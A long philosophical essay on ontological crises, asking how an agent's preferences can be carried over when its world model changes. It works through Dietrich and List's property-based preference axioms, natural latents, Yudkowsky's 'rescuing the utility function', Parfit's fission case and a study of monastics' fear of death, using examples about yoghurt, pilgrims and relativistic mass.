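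A learned test can be wrong even if it does well on new examples. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) studied probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect a concept in a neural network's internal activity. Using a network that recognizes images, they trained one probe for a concept such as "horse" on 50 images with horses and 50 without. They then collected images without horses that this probe had mistaken for horses, and trained a second probe to tell those images from other images without horses.

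For each of 148 concepts, the researchers tested both probes on 100 images with the concept and 100 without. The first kind was right 81% of the time on average and the second kind 74%, when guessing would give 50%. A probe can evidently score well by detecting features that tend to accompany horses. The two probes for a concept also responded to similar patterns of activity, which suggests that the ordinary probes rely on such features too. The ordinary probes may also detect something of the horse itself, and the experiment used only one network, whose way of representing images didn't change. Still, the experiment shows that an agent shouldn't trust a test for carbon merely because the test is accurate on samples like the old ones, since the features that used to accompany carbon may no longer do so in a new model.

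### Structure that both models share

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, look for conditions that guarantee a translation exists. They study latent variables, which are unobserved quantities that a model uses to explain observations. In their setup, two agents predict the same pair of observations but may explain them with different latent variables. The result also applies to one agent before and after a change of model.

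They define two conditions:

- A latent variable *mediates* between the observations if, once we know its value, neither observation gives any further information about the other.
- A latent variable is *redundant* if each observation is enough by itself to determine its value.

A natural latent meets both conditions. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. We can estimate the temperature very precisely from any one of several well-separated portions of the gas. Once we know the temperature, we can learn almost nothing about the details of one portion from the details of another.

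Their central theorem states that any variable that mediates between the observations determines every redundant variable. Once we know the value of the mediating variable, the observations are independent. But the redundant variable can be calculated from either observation, with the same result. Two independent quantities can't always agree unless they have only one possible value, so the mediating variable must fix the value of the redundant one.

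De Blanc describes an agent that wants to keep a region at a certain temperature and then adopts a quantum model without atoms. Suppose there are thermometers in different parts of the region, and any one reading is enough to determine the temperature. If the quantum model predicts the same readings as the old model, and its variables fully explain why the thermometers agree, then those variables determine the temperature. The agent can therefore recover its goal in principle, even though its new model has no atoms.

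This argument requires the old variable to be redundant, but not to mediate. If it does mediate, redundancy is also necessary for a general guarantee, because a new model may use either the first or the second observation as its latent variable. An old variable that can be translated into every permitted model must therefore be computable from each observation alone.

The theorem also holds approximately. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes the median result, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The second batch nearly always reveals the median of the first, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The theorem then implies that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first median.

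The conditions are hard to meet. The two models must make the same predictions about the relevant observations, but agents often change models because the new one predicts better. The two corridors, for example, differ in how many steps it takes to get from one end to the other. Wentworth and Lorell require agreement only about the observations that the translation uses, so the theorem may still apply to the parts of the world that the old model predicted correctly.

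Redundancy can fail for ordinary properties. If fruit is mixed evenly through a yoghurt, you can tell from any spoonful that the yoghurt is fruity. If the fruit is all at the bottom, you can't tell from a spoonful taken from the top, and the theorem doesn't guarantee a translation based on these two spoonfuls. Even when the theorem does guarantee a translation, the agent still has to find it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would have to work out which words refer to natural latents over which parts of the world.

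The theorem also doesn't settle what to do about carbon-14. Two samples from an ordinary lump of carbon will both reveal that the lump is carbon, so a new model that explains their agreement must also determine that it is carbon. But the theorem covers only cases to which the old model gave some probability. If the old model gave no probability to a lump of pure carbon-14, two translations can agree about every lump the agent considered possible but disagree about this one.

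A translation can also succeed without preserving what the agent valued. Suppose the front of every yoghurt pot and the shop's website both state whether the yoghurt is "natural", and they always agree. Either one is enough to determine whether a yoghurt has the label, so any model that fully explains their agreement must also determine which yoghurts have it. After her nutrition course, Ines can explain the agreement by the producer's decision about how to market the yoghurt. Her new model therefore contains an exact counterpart of the label, but if she wanted something in the yoghurt itself, this counterpart gives her no reason to buy it.

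## What the theory says when a valued property does not exist

After her nutrition course, Ines can still find the word "natural" on a pot of yoghurt, but she can't find anything in the yoghurt that the word describes. She might conclude that no yoghurt is natural, because milk becomes yoghurt only through processing, or that every yoghurt is natural, because all yoghurt consists of ordinary matter that obeys the laws of chemistry. She might decide that she had been treating two properties as one, such as containing no additives and having gone through little processing. Or she might conclude that there is no fact about which yoghurts are natural.

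Dietrich and List don't discuss these possibilities, but we can derive a verdict on each from their axioms.

According to the basic rule, an option's salient bundle contains only properties that the option has. If no yoghurt was ever natural, then "natural" was never in any bundle, and Ines should have been indifferent between two pots that differed only in their labels. But she always took the one labelled "natural". The version of the theory with a perception function can describe this, because it allows her to perceive a property that the yoghurt lacks. We can also say that she was ranking yoghurts as her old model represented them. Either way, the discovery changes the bundles that she assigns to yoghurts, and her ranking of bundles can stay the same.

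### When nothing has the property

Suppose Ines concludes that no yoghurt is natural, and that "natural" was her only salient property. Every yoghurt now has the empty bundle, so by the equal-properties axiom she is indifferent between all of them. This is still a complete ranking, whereas de Blanc's agent, whose utility function was defined in terms of atoms, had no ranking of the states in its new model. Because all the yoghurts tie, any other property that becomes salient and appeals to her, even a blue lid, is enough to determine what she buys.

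Ines's neighbour may always have avoided natural yoghurt, perhaps because she distrusted it. Now that nothing is natural, the two women have the same preferences. Dietrich and List define the weighing relation only over sets of properties that some option has in full, so it no longer ranks {natural}. But if the chemistry turned out to be wrong, the women would disagree again. Ines therefore has a reason to remember her whole original ranking of sets of properties, including the part that no longer applies to any option.

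To be completely indifferent, Ines must also be certain that her old picture, in which the labelled yoghurts are natural, is wrong. Suppose the weighing function W gives {natural} a value of 3 and the empty bundle a value of 0, and she still gives the old picture a 1% probability. A labelled yoghurt then has an expected value of 0.03 and an unlabelled one 0. Since nothing else is salient, she still chooses the labelled yoghurt.

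If a valued property does not exist, any other salient properties determine the ranking. Suppose Ines also cares about fat, and W gives {low-fat} a value of 1. When she believed the labels, she preferred a full-fat yoghurt labelled natural to a low-fat one that wasn't, by 3 to 1. If she thinks the label has only a 1% chance of being right, she prefers the low-fat yoghurt, by 1 to 0.03. If she is certain that nothing is natural, fat alone determines her ranking.

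This assumes that she had already ranked {low-fat} against the empty bundle. If every low-fat yoghurt in her old model was natural and every full-fat one wasn't, she had only compared {natural, low-fat} with the empty bundle. She might have wanted those yoghurts only because they were natural. In that case, she needs to make a new judgement about {low-fat}, even though the property is familiar to her.

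Ines will make the same choices among yoghurts whether or not she stops caring about naturalness. The unsatisfied-additions axiom describes what happens when a property becomes salient, but it also applies in reverse, when a property stops being salient. The motivational states {natural, low-fat} and {low-fat} differ only in "natural", which no yoghurt has, so her preference between any two yoghurts must be the same in both states.

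However, the smaller state has to be possible for her. Suppose she thinks about fat only as part of a general concern with naturalness, so that "natural" and "low-fat" are always salient together or not at all. She still prefers low-fat yoghurt as long as she cares about naturalness, but if she stops caring, fat stops being salient too and she becomes indifferent between all the yoghurts. Giving up one concern can also lead her to take up another. If her interest in naturalness had kept her from thinking about price, she might start buying the cheapest yoghurt once she lost that interest.

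### When everything has the property

Ines also used to count chemicals against a yoghurt. On the course she learns that all food consists of chemicals. If containing chemicals is the only salient property, every yoghurt has the bundle {contains chemicals}, and she is again indifferent between them.

The result is less simple if fat is salient too. The low-fat yoghurts now have the bundle {contains chemicals, low-fat} and the others have {contains chemicals}. She ranks {low-fat} above the empty bundle, but that doesn't determine how she ranks these two bundles. She may value low fat only in food that she considers wholesome, and prefer the creamy kind if she is going to eat chemicals anyway. A property that no longer distinguishes any two options can therefore still affect how she ranks them.

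The shared-additions axiom rules out this effect. If it holds, and if fat can be salient to Ines by itself, she will rank the yoghurts the same way whether or not she thinks about chemicals. The weaker unsatisfied-additions axiom doesn't guarantee this. If an agent satisfies only the weaker axiom, forgetting about a property that everything has may change her choices, although forgetting about one that nothing has will not.

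The two situations are also more alike than they seem, because if no yoghurt is natural, then every yoghurt has the property of not being natural. Suppose this negative property was the salient one because Ines disliked artificial food more than she liked natural food. When she discovers that no yoghurt is natural, she learns that every yoghurt has a property she dislikes, and only the stronger axiom guarantees that her ranking by fat will stay the same.

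### When the property splits in two

Newtonian mass is a well-known example of a property that may have split, because it has two possible successors in relativity: rest mass (also called proper mass) and relativistic mass. The philosopher Hartry Field discussed the case in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). He wrote that Newton's word "partially denoted proper mass and partially denoted relativistic mass", as quoted in Rivadulla's *The Newtonian Limit of Relativity Theory and the Rationality of Theory Change* (2004). On his view, the word did not fully denote either.

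Suppose a collector wants a lump of metal with a mass of about two kilograms and cares about nothing else. He then learns about relativity. He could translate the property he wants as having a rest mass of two kilograms, as having a relativistic mass of two kilograms, or as having either. Some lumps are at rest, and others are flying past him at 87% of the speed of light, which makes their relativistic mass about twice their rest mass:

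| Rest mass and speed | Passes rest-mass test | Passes relativistic-mass test | Passes either test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kg, at rest | yes | yes | yes |
| 1 kg, at rest | no | no | no |
| 2 kg, fast | yes | no | yes |
| 1 kg, fast | no | yes | yes |

The collector has only ever ranked lumps that were at rest or moving slowly, and all three translations fit those preferences. But they give different rankings of the two fast lumps. If he goes by rest mass, he prefers the one with a rest mass of two kilograms. If he goes by relativistic mass, he prefers the other. If he accepts either, he is indifferent between them. Each translation yields a complete and transitive order that satisfies the axioms, so he can't use the axioms to choose among the translations.

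He could also make both new properties salient instead of looking for a single replacement. A lump at rest then has both properties or neither, as before. But each fast lump has only one of them, and he has never ranked those bundles. If his weighing relation is complete, transitive and separable, he must value at least one of the properties by itself. Otherwise, adding them one at a time to an empty bundle could never produce a bundle that he ranks above the empty one. He may still be indifferent to the other property or even dislike it.

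Philosophers and physicists disagree about whether mass really did split. Rivadulla argues that relativity has only one mass. A body's energy E and momentum p depend on the frame of reference from which we measure them, but the quantity

m = √(E²/c² − p²) / c

is the same in every frame. He therefore thinks that "mass" has referred to the same thing all along, and he cites a similar reply to Field by John Earman. Petkov, in *On Relativistic Mass*, finds it "exceedingly obvious" that there are two masses. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, defends a more general position that favours Rivadulla's side. He accepts that the definitions of theoretical terms are imprecise, but argues that this does not normally make it indeterminate what the terms refer to.

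If Rivadulla is right, rest mass is the correct translation of "mass", but it doesn't follow that the collector wanted rest mass. He may have liked two-kilogram lumps because of how hard they are to push. Rivadulla gives the force needed to accelerate a moving body. At 87% of the speed of light, this force is about eight times the Newtonian value along the direction of motion and about two times sideways. At that speed, a lump with a rest mass of one kilogram therefore resists a push from behind like an eight-kilogram lump and a push from the side like a two-kilogram lump. Neither of the two masses measures how hard the lump is to push in every direction.

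A similar gap can arise even when a property has one clear successor. *From Mass to Energy-Momentum* (2026) proposes that in relativistic field theory the successor of mass is rest-energy (divided by c²), which keeps only some of mass's former roles. An agent who valued mass for one of the lost roles would have no reason to value its successor.

Rivat (2025), in *How theoretical terms effectively refer*, suggests judging whether a term refers by looking only at the domain where its theory is empirically accurate. This may be a good test of whether the old property was real. But Newtonian mechanics is accurate only for slow lumps, and the collector's three translations agree about those, so the test is unlikely to help him choose a translation for fast ones.

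### When there is no fact whether an option has the property

If Field is right, there may be no fact about whether a fast lump has the mass the collector always wanted. Dietrich and List assume that every property picks out a definite set of options. If there is no such fact, the fast lumps are neither definitely in the set nor definitely outside it, so their salient bundles are undefined. The rule that derives preferences from bundles then gives no result for any comparison involving a fast lump.

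Dietrich and List allow an agent's preferences to have gaps where the weighing relation doesn't rank two bundles. But the collector's weighing relation has no such gap, since he ranks having the right mass above not having it. He instead lacks a definite bundle for each lump.

We can extend the rule to cover this case. We call each acceptable way of making the property precise a sharpening, and the collector weakly prefers x to y exactly when he would do so under every sharpening. If his sharpenings include both the rest-mass and the relativistic-mass test, with or without the third translation, the two-kilogram lump at rest ranks first because it passes every test. The one-kilogram lump at rest ranks last because it fails every test. The two fast lumps rank in between and form the only one of the six pairs that is left unranked. The ranking is transitive because it keeps only what several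 transitive rankings have in common.

The lack of a ranking between the fast lumps differs from indifference. Suppose the collector also slightly likes blue, and someone paints the fast two-kilogram lump blue. If he had been indifferent, he would now prefer the painted lump. But under the relativistic-mass test he still prefers the other fast lump, because he cares much more about mass than about colour, so the pair remains unranked.

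This makes him vulnerable to bad exchanges. He may swap the blue lump for the fast one-kilogram lump, and then swap that for an unpainted fast two-kilogram lump, since in each case he doesn't prefer either lump to the other. He ends up with a lump that is the same as his first except that it isn't blue, which is worse under every sharpening. He can avoid this by refusing any lump he ranks below one he has already given up, but the ranking itself doesn't require this.

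He could complete the ranking by giving each test a probability of 50%. The fast lumps would then tie, and the blue paint would decide between them. But, as in the middle of de Blanc's corridor, it is unclear what such probabilities would measure. The partial ranking seems better here, because it leaves open only the comparison the sharpenings disagree about. It is less useful to an agent whose sharpenings disagree about nearly every pair of options, because that agent could end up with almost no ranking. This didn't happen to Ines when she concluded that nothing was natural.

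### A pilgrim who stops believing in holy places

When an agent's weighing relation isn't separable, losing one property can reverse the agent's attitude to another. Imagine a pilgrim for whom two properties of a destination are salient, that it is holy and that it is hard to reach. He thinks that hardship makes a pilgrimage better and any other journey worse, so he ranks the bundles as follows:

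{holy, hard to reach} > {holy} > ∅ > {hard to reach}

A pilgrim believes that a mountain shrine and a village well are both holy, and he prefers the shrine because it is harder to reach. He then concludes that no place is holy. This leaves the shrine with the bundle {hard to reach} and the well with the empty bundle. He ranks the empty bundle higher, so he now prefers the well and avoids the difficult journeys he used to seek out. The shopper who wanted buns only with burgers ranked her bundles in the same pattern.

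This verdict is reasonable because hardship never appealed to the pilgrim by itself. Even when he was devout, he would have taken the easy road to market. If he kept climbing to the shrine after losing his faith, he would be enduring hardship for something he no longer believed he was getting.

But his old ranking may not show how he should feel about hardship in a world without holy places. Perhaps he disliked a hard journey to an ordinary town because it used up strength he could have spent on a pilgrimage. Without pilgrimages, this reason disappears. We can represent this change with a context property, "there are holy places to visit". If this property was always salient, every bundle he ranked while he believed included it, and no bundle he now faces does. His old ranking then does not apply to the shrine and the well.

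As with the Bordeaux reply, we need independent evidence that the added property mattered. An observer could have watched the pilgrim in winter, when snow closed the roads to all the holy places. If he avoided hard journeys even then, he probably wasn't saving his strength for a pilgrimage, which makes the verdict that he should now choose the well more credible.

The verdict also depends on the model treating a property that is absent the same way as one the pilgrim isn't thinking about. A place that is hard to reach has the bundle {hard to reach} both when he notices that it isn't holy and when he isn't thinking about holiness at all, so the model gives him the same attitude to hardship in both cases. But a man might enjoy a steep walk when he isn't thinking about religion and resent the same walk when he is thinking about how unholy its destination is. This man violates the unsatisfied-additions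 axiom, because his preference between two places that aren't holy changes when holiness becomes salient.

We can describe him without violating the axiom if we add "not holy" as a separate salient property. After he loses his faith, every place has this property. He avoids hard journeys while he still minds that nothing is holy, and enjoys them again once he stops minding. Whether he stops caring about holiness therefore makes a difference, as it did not for the original pilgrim, and we get the right answer from the model only if we know that the absence of holiness matters to him.

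Suppose instead that the original pilgrim had concluded that every place is holy. If holiness remained salient, he would compare {holy, hard to reach} with {holy} and take the hard road even when going to market. He might instead stop thinking about holiness, since it no longer distinguishes one place from another, and then he would take the easy road. Whether every place is holy or none is, no place is holier than another. Once the pilgrim has assigned each place a definite bundle and ranked the bundles, the axioms determine where he will prefer to go. They don't determine whether all places are holy or none are, or whether he should go on caring about holiness.

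## Ways of replacing a lost property

The pilgrim who no longer believes in holy places has several ways to decide what to care about now:

- He can drop holiness from the properties that matter to him.
- He can move his concern to whatever comes closest to doing what holiness did. For example, he might start to care whether people revere a place.
- He can go back to the reason he wanted to visit holy places, such as finding calm, and look for places that still provide it.
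- He can deny that his concern ever depended on theology. Perhaps he loved the shrine for its bells and its centuries of visitors, and these are as real as they ever were.

His choice affects where he goes. If he drops holiness, he prefers the village well, because he ranks the empty bundle above {hard to reach}. If he replaces holiness with reverence in his ranking, he still climbs to the mountain shrine, provided people revere both the shrine and the well. If he goes back to calm, he has to work out how calm each place would make him. If he denies that he has lost anything he cared about, he climbs to the shrine.

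Dietrich and List's model can record each of these decisions, mostly as a change in the pilgrim's motivational state, but it has no rule for choosing the new state. It also creates a difficulty for anyone who moves a concern. Suppose the pilgrim, while he still believed, knew of a hero's tomb that people revered but that he never thought holy. He noticed the reverence and was still indifferent between the tomb and an ordinary town, so his weighing relation ranks {revered} level with the empty bundle. If that relation is stable, he will stay indifferent however much he now attends to reverence. To move his concern, he has to change the relation, unless he had never ranked {revered} before, in which case he can extend it without contradicting his existing rankings.

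### Dropping the property

Dropping a lost property works best when the person had no further reason to care about it. A hotel guest who avoids room 13 only because she thinks it unlucky has no reason to look for a substitute once she stops believing in luck.

She risks dropping too much. In *Rescuing the utility function*, an article on the online reference site Arbital, AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines people who value warmth for its own sake and want the world to be warm, not just to feel warm themselves. Physicists then prove that heat is disordered kinetic energy. These people could conclude that heat was an illusion and that the universe contains only particles without any temperature. Yudkowsky replies that this conclusion mixes a description, that heat is not among the basic ingredients of the universe, with an evaluation, that only basic ingredients are worth caring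 about. No physicist has proved the evaluation. Anyone who accepted it would also have to stop valuing happiness, since happiness involves neurons firing.

Yudkowsky concedes that it is coherent to drop a lost property. Someone who has lost all feeling for warmth doesn't want it back, and someone who values warmth as kinetic energy doesn't want to lose it, so a confused person who wants only to be consistent could become either. He appeals instead to what such a person already feels, and suggests that it isn't sensible to end up valuing nothing. This is a good reason not to drop every property that turns out to have parts, but a weaker reason to keep any particular one, because someone who stops caring about warmth still has her other values.

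### Moving the concern to something else

Yudkowsky's own rule is that when something we value turns out to consist of something else, we should by default feel the same way about what it consists of. He calls this "rescuing the utility function" and offers it as advice, not a description of what people do. People who love warmth will feel nothing when they imagine vibrating particles, because their feelings attach to the picture of the world they were born with. He suggests that they deliberately imagine warmth whenever they think of fast particles. He doesn't regard this as self-deception, since warmth is fast particles.

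Heat suits the rule well because we can see how vibration does everything that heat does. Fast particles jostle slower ones, so heat flows from hot things to cold things. If the molecules in an ice cube vibrate fast enough, they break loose and the ice melts. The relation between a sock and its threads is even clearer, and people don't feel they have lost the sock when they learn that it consists of threads.

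The rule is much less convincing when the replacement only resembles what was lost. People once thought that heat was a fluid called caloric. Suppose someone had decided that caloric was what made warm rooms good. The nearest thing to it in modern physics might be electricity, as Yudkowsky suggests, but she would gain nothing by filling her rooms with electric charge. Arbital introduces a related topic, what people would want if they knew all the facts, with the question of whether to bring lemonade to someone who asks for orange juice when there is none in the refrigerator. The pilgrim who turns to revered places may likewise be settling for a substitute, because holiness, as he understood it, did not consist of people's reverence.

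Many difficult cases lie between these two. If we had always grouped the heat of chilli peppers with the heat of a fireplace, we could go on valuing both kinds or decide that we only ever wanted one. *Ontological Crises* (2018), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, complains that writers on the subject usually choose examples where it is fairly obvious what people would want. The complaint applies to heat, but free will is harder. Yudkowsky thinks it may be impossible to define coherently what our minds demand under that name. In that case free will doesn't consist of anything in the universe, and the best we can do is find something similar. A sceptic can add that our concepts of people, pain and happiness developed piecemeal, so there may be no principled way to translate them into the terms of physics. Yudkowsky advises mapping our feelings onto the world as well as we can, but the available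 maps may all be poor.

### Going back to a deeper reason

LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* gives a believer's loss of faith in God as a clear human example of a crisis caused by a change of world model. The believer has to rebuild her preferences to fit her new view of the world. She may have little to translate, because most of a believer's preferences are about people, places and things that still exist in a world without God. But the loss is serious for someone who holds that an act is good only because God wants it.

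Arbital's article describes three options for this person. She can despair, she can look for whatever is most like God and obey that, or she can set aside the theory that goodness is what God wants. If she sets the theory aside, she returns to the feelings about right and wrong that led her to it and attaches them to the world as she now understands it. Yudkowsky finds this last option the most appealing because her theory rested on a factual mistake. He likewise recommends that the person who valued caloric go back to her liking for warmth, which never depended on the fluid.

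To go back like this, an agent needs to distinguish basic properties from derived ones. A property is basic for an agent if she values it for its own sake, and derived if she values it because it brings about or indicates some other property. Dietrich and List cite von Wright's closely related distinction between extrinsic and intrinsic preferences, but they put all the salient properties into one set without recording which depend on which.

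We can add the distinction with their extension to uncertain prospects. Suppose the pilgrim's only basic concerns are calm, weighted 10, and a hard journey, weighted −2. He thinks he has a 70% chance of finding calm at the shrine and a 40% chance at the well. The shrine is then worth 7 − 2 = 5 to him and the well 4, so he climbs to the shrine. If he concludes that there are no holy places but thinks silence and mountain air made him calm, these probabilities stay the same and he keeps climbing. If he instead thinks his belief in the shrine's holiness had calmed him, he may lower the shrine's probability to 40%. The shrine is then worth 4 − 2 = 2, so he goes to the well. He doesn't need new weights, because "holy" was never a basic property for him and losing it affects only his beliefs.

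The pilgrim's past choices may not show which of his reasons was basic. Dietrich and List discuss the same difficulty for moral theories, which can agree about which acts are permissible but disagree about why. They cite Derek Parfit's argument that the best versions of three rival moral theories lead to essentially the same recommendations. Such agreement can end when a property disappears. Suppose one woman helps her neighbours because God commands it, and another obeys God because she thinks his commands make people happy. They act alike as long as both believe. If both lose their faith, the woman who cared about happiness can carry on, while the other has to find a new reason or stop.

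It is also hard to say how far back an agent should go. Yudkowsky points out that the belief that God created all souls equal helped bring about opposition to slavery. If we rejected every value that people reached through a false belief, we might lose the belief that everyone has rights. But how someone came to hold a value can differ from why she holds it now. A person may first care about equality because of a sermon and later care about it for its own sake. It is then basic for her, and she has no reason to give it up when she stops believing the sermon. She should therefore go back only through the reasons she has now.

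This advice still leaves hard cases, because people can be deeply attached to values that others are glad to see disappear. Yudkowsky notes that the ancient Greeks might have been horrified by how little later generations would value a glorious death in battle. He leaves open which moral theories an agent should keep and which she should rebuild from her feelings.

### Denying that anything was lost

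Yudkowsky also describes Alice, who believes in private property and then realizes that her body constantly exchanges atoms with air that belongs to everyone. She wonders whether anyone can own atoms. One answer is that she owns a changing collection of them and needn't worry about the details. Her belief in property didn't rest on a theory of atoms, so she can keep the belief, the properties she cares about and her ranking of them. This answer is most plausible when people have long managed a practice without consulting the theory.

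However, anyone who is reluctant to change can make the same claim. Suppose a merchant sells old bones as relics that cure the sick. When his customers learn that the bones cure nobody, he can't plausibly tell them that their interest in relics never depended on the cure. To separate this case from Alice's, we could ask whether people would still have cared if they had always known the truth. Yudkowsky suggests a test of this kind for rescues. The test gives the right answers here, since Alice would probably still have believed in property, and the customers wouldn't have bought the bones. It is less reliable for values that upbringing shapes deeply. A person who grew up with different beliefs might have had different values, even if her actual values don't depend on the beliefs she gave up.

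### Ideal reasons as replacements

The pilgrim might find a replacement by asking what he ought to care about. Dietrich and List allow for an ideal function, which assigns to each context the properties that an agent ought to focus on there. It has the same form as the function that describes what actually motivates the agent. If the ideal function assigned "helps people in need" to a world without holy places, the pilgrim would have his replacement.

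But Dietrich and List take this function as an input, and different moral theories supply different ones. They give three examples:

- According to the self-interest theory, only properties that directly affect the agent are relevant, and more of a good thing is usually better.
- According to a utilitarian theory, the welfare of everyone affected is relevant, and the weighing relation ranks outcomes by the total.
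- According to a theory inspired by the philosopher John Rawls, the relevant properties concern the resources of the least advantaged members of society.

The pilgrim therefore has to choose a theory before he can use the normative version of the model to work out what to care about. Dietrich and List think an agent can ask himself which reasons are genuine and gain some influence over what motivates him, but they don't say how he should answer that question.

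The theories also rely on properties that might turn out not to exist. To apply the self-interest theory, an agent has to know which future person will be him. To find the least advantaged person, we have to know which benefits and burdens belong to the same life. The utilitarian needs only the total, which stays the same however we divide it among people. If there is no lasting self, utilitarianism is therefore less affected than the other two theories.

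### One patient and two survivors

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit argued that identity is not what matters when we care about surviving. His best-known argument uses an imaginary operation, retold here with a patient called Nora. Her body is failing, and a surgeon can transplant half of her brain into a healthy body. The person who wakes up will have Nora's memories, character and plans. People have survived with half a brain, so Nora seems to survive too.

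Suppose the surgeon transplants each half into a different body and both operations succeed. Each person who wakes up has the same relation to Nora as the single survivor had. Nora can't be identical with both, because they are different people, and nothing makes her one rather than the other. The natural conclusion is that she is neither. Yet it would be strange for her to dread this outcome as much as death, since it only adds a second success to the first. Parfit concluded that what matters is psychological continuity, meaning overlapping connections of memory, intention and character. Identity seems to matter because it normally comes with continuity.

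We can describe Nora's three possible outcomes by two properties:

| Transplants that succeed | Is the same person as Nora | Is psychologically continuous with Nora |
|---|---|---|
| One | yes | yes |
| Two | no | one survivor in each body |
| None | no | no |

If "someone will be the same person as me" is her only salient property, the equal-properties axiom implies that she is indifferent between both transplants succeeding and neither succeeding. She would pay the surgeon to destroy half of her brain so that only one transplant could succeed. If "someone will be continuous with me" is her only salient property, she is indifferent between one transplant succeeding and both succeeding. If both properties are salient, she has to rank a bundle that contains continuity without identity. That bundle never occurs in ordinary life, so her old preferences don't determine its rank.

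If Nora judges that two successes are better than none, she ranks {continuous} above the empty bundle. This supports only part of Parfit's conclusion, because she may still prefer one success to two and rank {same person, continuous} above {continuous}. To rule this out, Parfit must also claim that what happens to one half of her brain can't make her relation to the survivor with the other half less valuable. Many people find that claim obvious. A holist about reasons can reject it, because holists allow the value of one property to depend on what else is present.

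Parfit appeals to a deeper reason for caring about identity, which is that we valued it for the continuity it brings. Someone who concludes that she has no reason to care about her own future stops caring about it. If Nora instead transfers her concern to whatever best fills the role of her old self, she finds two equally good candidates and has no way to choose between them.

The philosopher Mark Johnston replied to Parfit that our ordinary concerns need no deep metaphysical fact to support them, so he denies that anything was lost. On this view, Nora didn't come to care about her future, or her daughter's, by reasoning from a theory of souls. If she learns that there are only brains, bodies and connected experiences, she has learned what a person's survival consists of, and she can go on caring about it. She can treat the double operation as a rare case where the ordinary concept breaks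 down. She may then reasonably care about both survivors, but it doesn't follow that identity is unimportant in the rest of life.

Parfit's defenders can ask why Nora should care about both survivors. The obvious answer is that both are continuous with her. She is also continuous with herself tomorrow, so continuity might explain all of her ordinary self-concern. They can add that once we know everything about the brains, bodies and experiences, whether we call a survivor "Nora" seems only a choice of words, which is no reason for her to dread an operation.

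Johnston's side can reverse this argument and say that facts about Nora's brain matter to her because together they amount to her survival, just as threads matter to someone who needs a sock. If a whole could matter only when its parts mattered separately, nothing would matter, since nobody cares about single particles. This reply is persuasive for ordinary life, where the parts always add up to one person. It helps less with the double operation, where Nora's identity depends on whether a surgeon succeeds with somebody else's new body. Parfit has a stronger case there for saying that identity shouldn't decide how she feels.

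### Fear of death among people who deny the self

Many Buddhists hold that no self lasts from one moment to the next, and Buddhist philosophers argue that fear of death rests on the illusion that one does. Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues (2018), in *Death and the Self*, tested whether people who deny a lasting self are less afraid of death. Participants from five groups rated how connected they expected to be with themselves in a week, a year and five years, from 0 (completely different) to 100 (exactly the same). They also rated their belief in an unchanging core self from 1 to 7. In a partly overlapping sample, participants ticked the thoughts that helped them cope with death, one of which was that no self stays the same anyway.

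| Group | People who rated the self | Connectedness | Core self | Cope by denying a lasting self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans | 101 | 78.7 | 5.45 | 0% of Christians, 9% of the nonreligious |
| Hindus in India | 60 | 56.8 | 5.38 | 67% |
| Buddhists in Bhutan | 99 | 52.1 | 2.99 | 75% |
| Lay Tibetans | 200 | 49.0 | 3.11 | 45% |
| Tibetan monastics | 60 | 6.1 | 1.71 | 95% |

The researchers measured fear with a 31-item questionnaire on what might frighten a person about dying within a year. They predicted that the monastics would be the least afraid, but the monastics were significantly more afraid than any other group. Lion's Roar's *Study Suggests Tibetan Buddhist Monastics Have an Above-average Fear of Death* reports that they scored especially high on fear of the self's annihilation. They were also the least willing to give up a slightly longer life to extend someone else's.

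This result fits Johnston's view that our concern for ourselves doesn't depend on a theory of the self. If it did, we would expect the people who most firmly reject the theory to be less concerned. But the monastics may have been reporting what their tradition teaches more than what they believed about themselves. They all rated connectedness after five years at exactly zero. Their average belief in a core self also didn't differ significantly from the 1.53 given by 30 Buddhist scholars whom the researchers asked to answer as a good Buddhist should. *Is death still frightening if you believe the self is an illusion?* (Jarrett, 2018) describes the monastics as monks in training, and people with decades of practice might respond differently.

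The groups also differed in country, education and way of life, so the study can't establish that denying the self makes anyone more afraid. Monastic training might simply draw attention to death. In Dietrich and List's terms, the end of the self could then be salient to a monk even though he officially denies that the self exists. Two-thirds of the Hindus said they coped by thinking that no self stays the same, but this answer is also hard to interpret, because Hindus on average believed in a core self almost as strongly as Americans did. Some of them may have meant only that a person's traits change.

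According to Lion's Roar, the researchers speculate that fear of death may be too instinctive for a philosophical belief to control. If so, we can infer little from the monastics' fear about what they would prefer on reflection, and Parfit could still be right that they have less reason to fear death. Their reluctance to give up time for someone else is harder to dismiss as instinct, because the researchers asked them to choose.

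### Whether felt experience is the last reason

The pilgrim who goes back from holiness to calm may find that a later theory undermines calm too. Some people hope that the search for deeper reasons ends in felt experience, which no theory could remove. One reader of Arbital's article argued that the heat we feel is basic and kinetic energy is only a model of it, since our models keep changing while the experience we start from stays the same.

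Pain is perhaps the strongest example. A patient can be wrong about what causes her pain, but if a theory implied that she felt nothing, her pain would be good evidence against it. Similarly, the pilgrim may discover that the shrine was never holy and still not doubt that he felt calm there. A person who values only her own experience would be protected from an ontological crisis much as de Blanc's agents are when their goals concern only their own inputs.

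But many people's reasons don't end there. Yudkowsky assumes that we want our friends to be happy and wouldn't be satisfied with merely believing that they are. A man may keep a promise to a dead friend even though nobody will ever feel any different because of it. Someone who thinks that only experience matters can explain concern for living friends by counting everyone's experience, but she then needs a test for who has experiences and how strong they are. Whether she cares what happens to a crab will depend on her theory of which nervous systems can feel pain, and that theory may change.

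Some philosophers, called illusionists, go further and hold that experiences don't have the private felt qualities they seem to have. If they are right, "felt" might turn out, like "caloric", to refer to nothing real. The patient would then have to decide whether to drop the word, replace it, look for the reason behind it or insist that she never meant anything so theoretical. She could reasonably insist, because she is much surer that she wants to be rid of the pain than she is of any theory of what pain is.

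A person's own present experience is therefore the best candidate for a property that no theory can take away. But it doesn't help her much to rank futures, which she needs to do. Before the double operation, Nora may be certain that she cares about what she will feel, but if one survivor will be in pain and the other won't, she still has to decide whose feelings to count.
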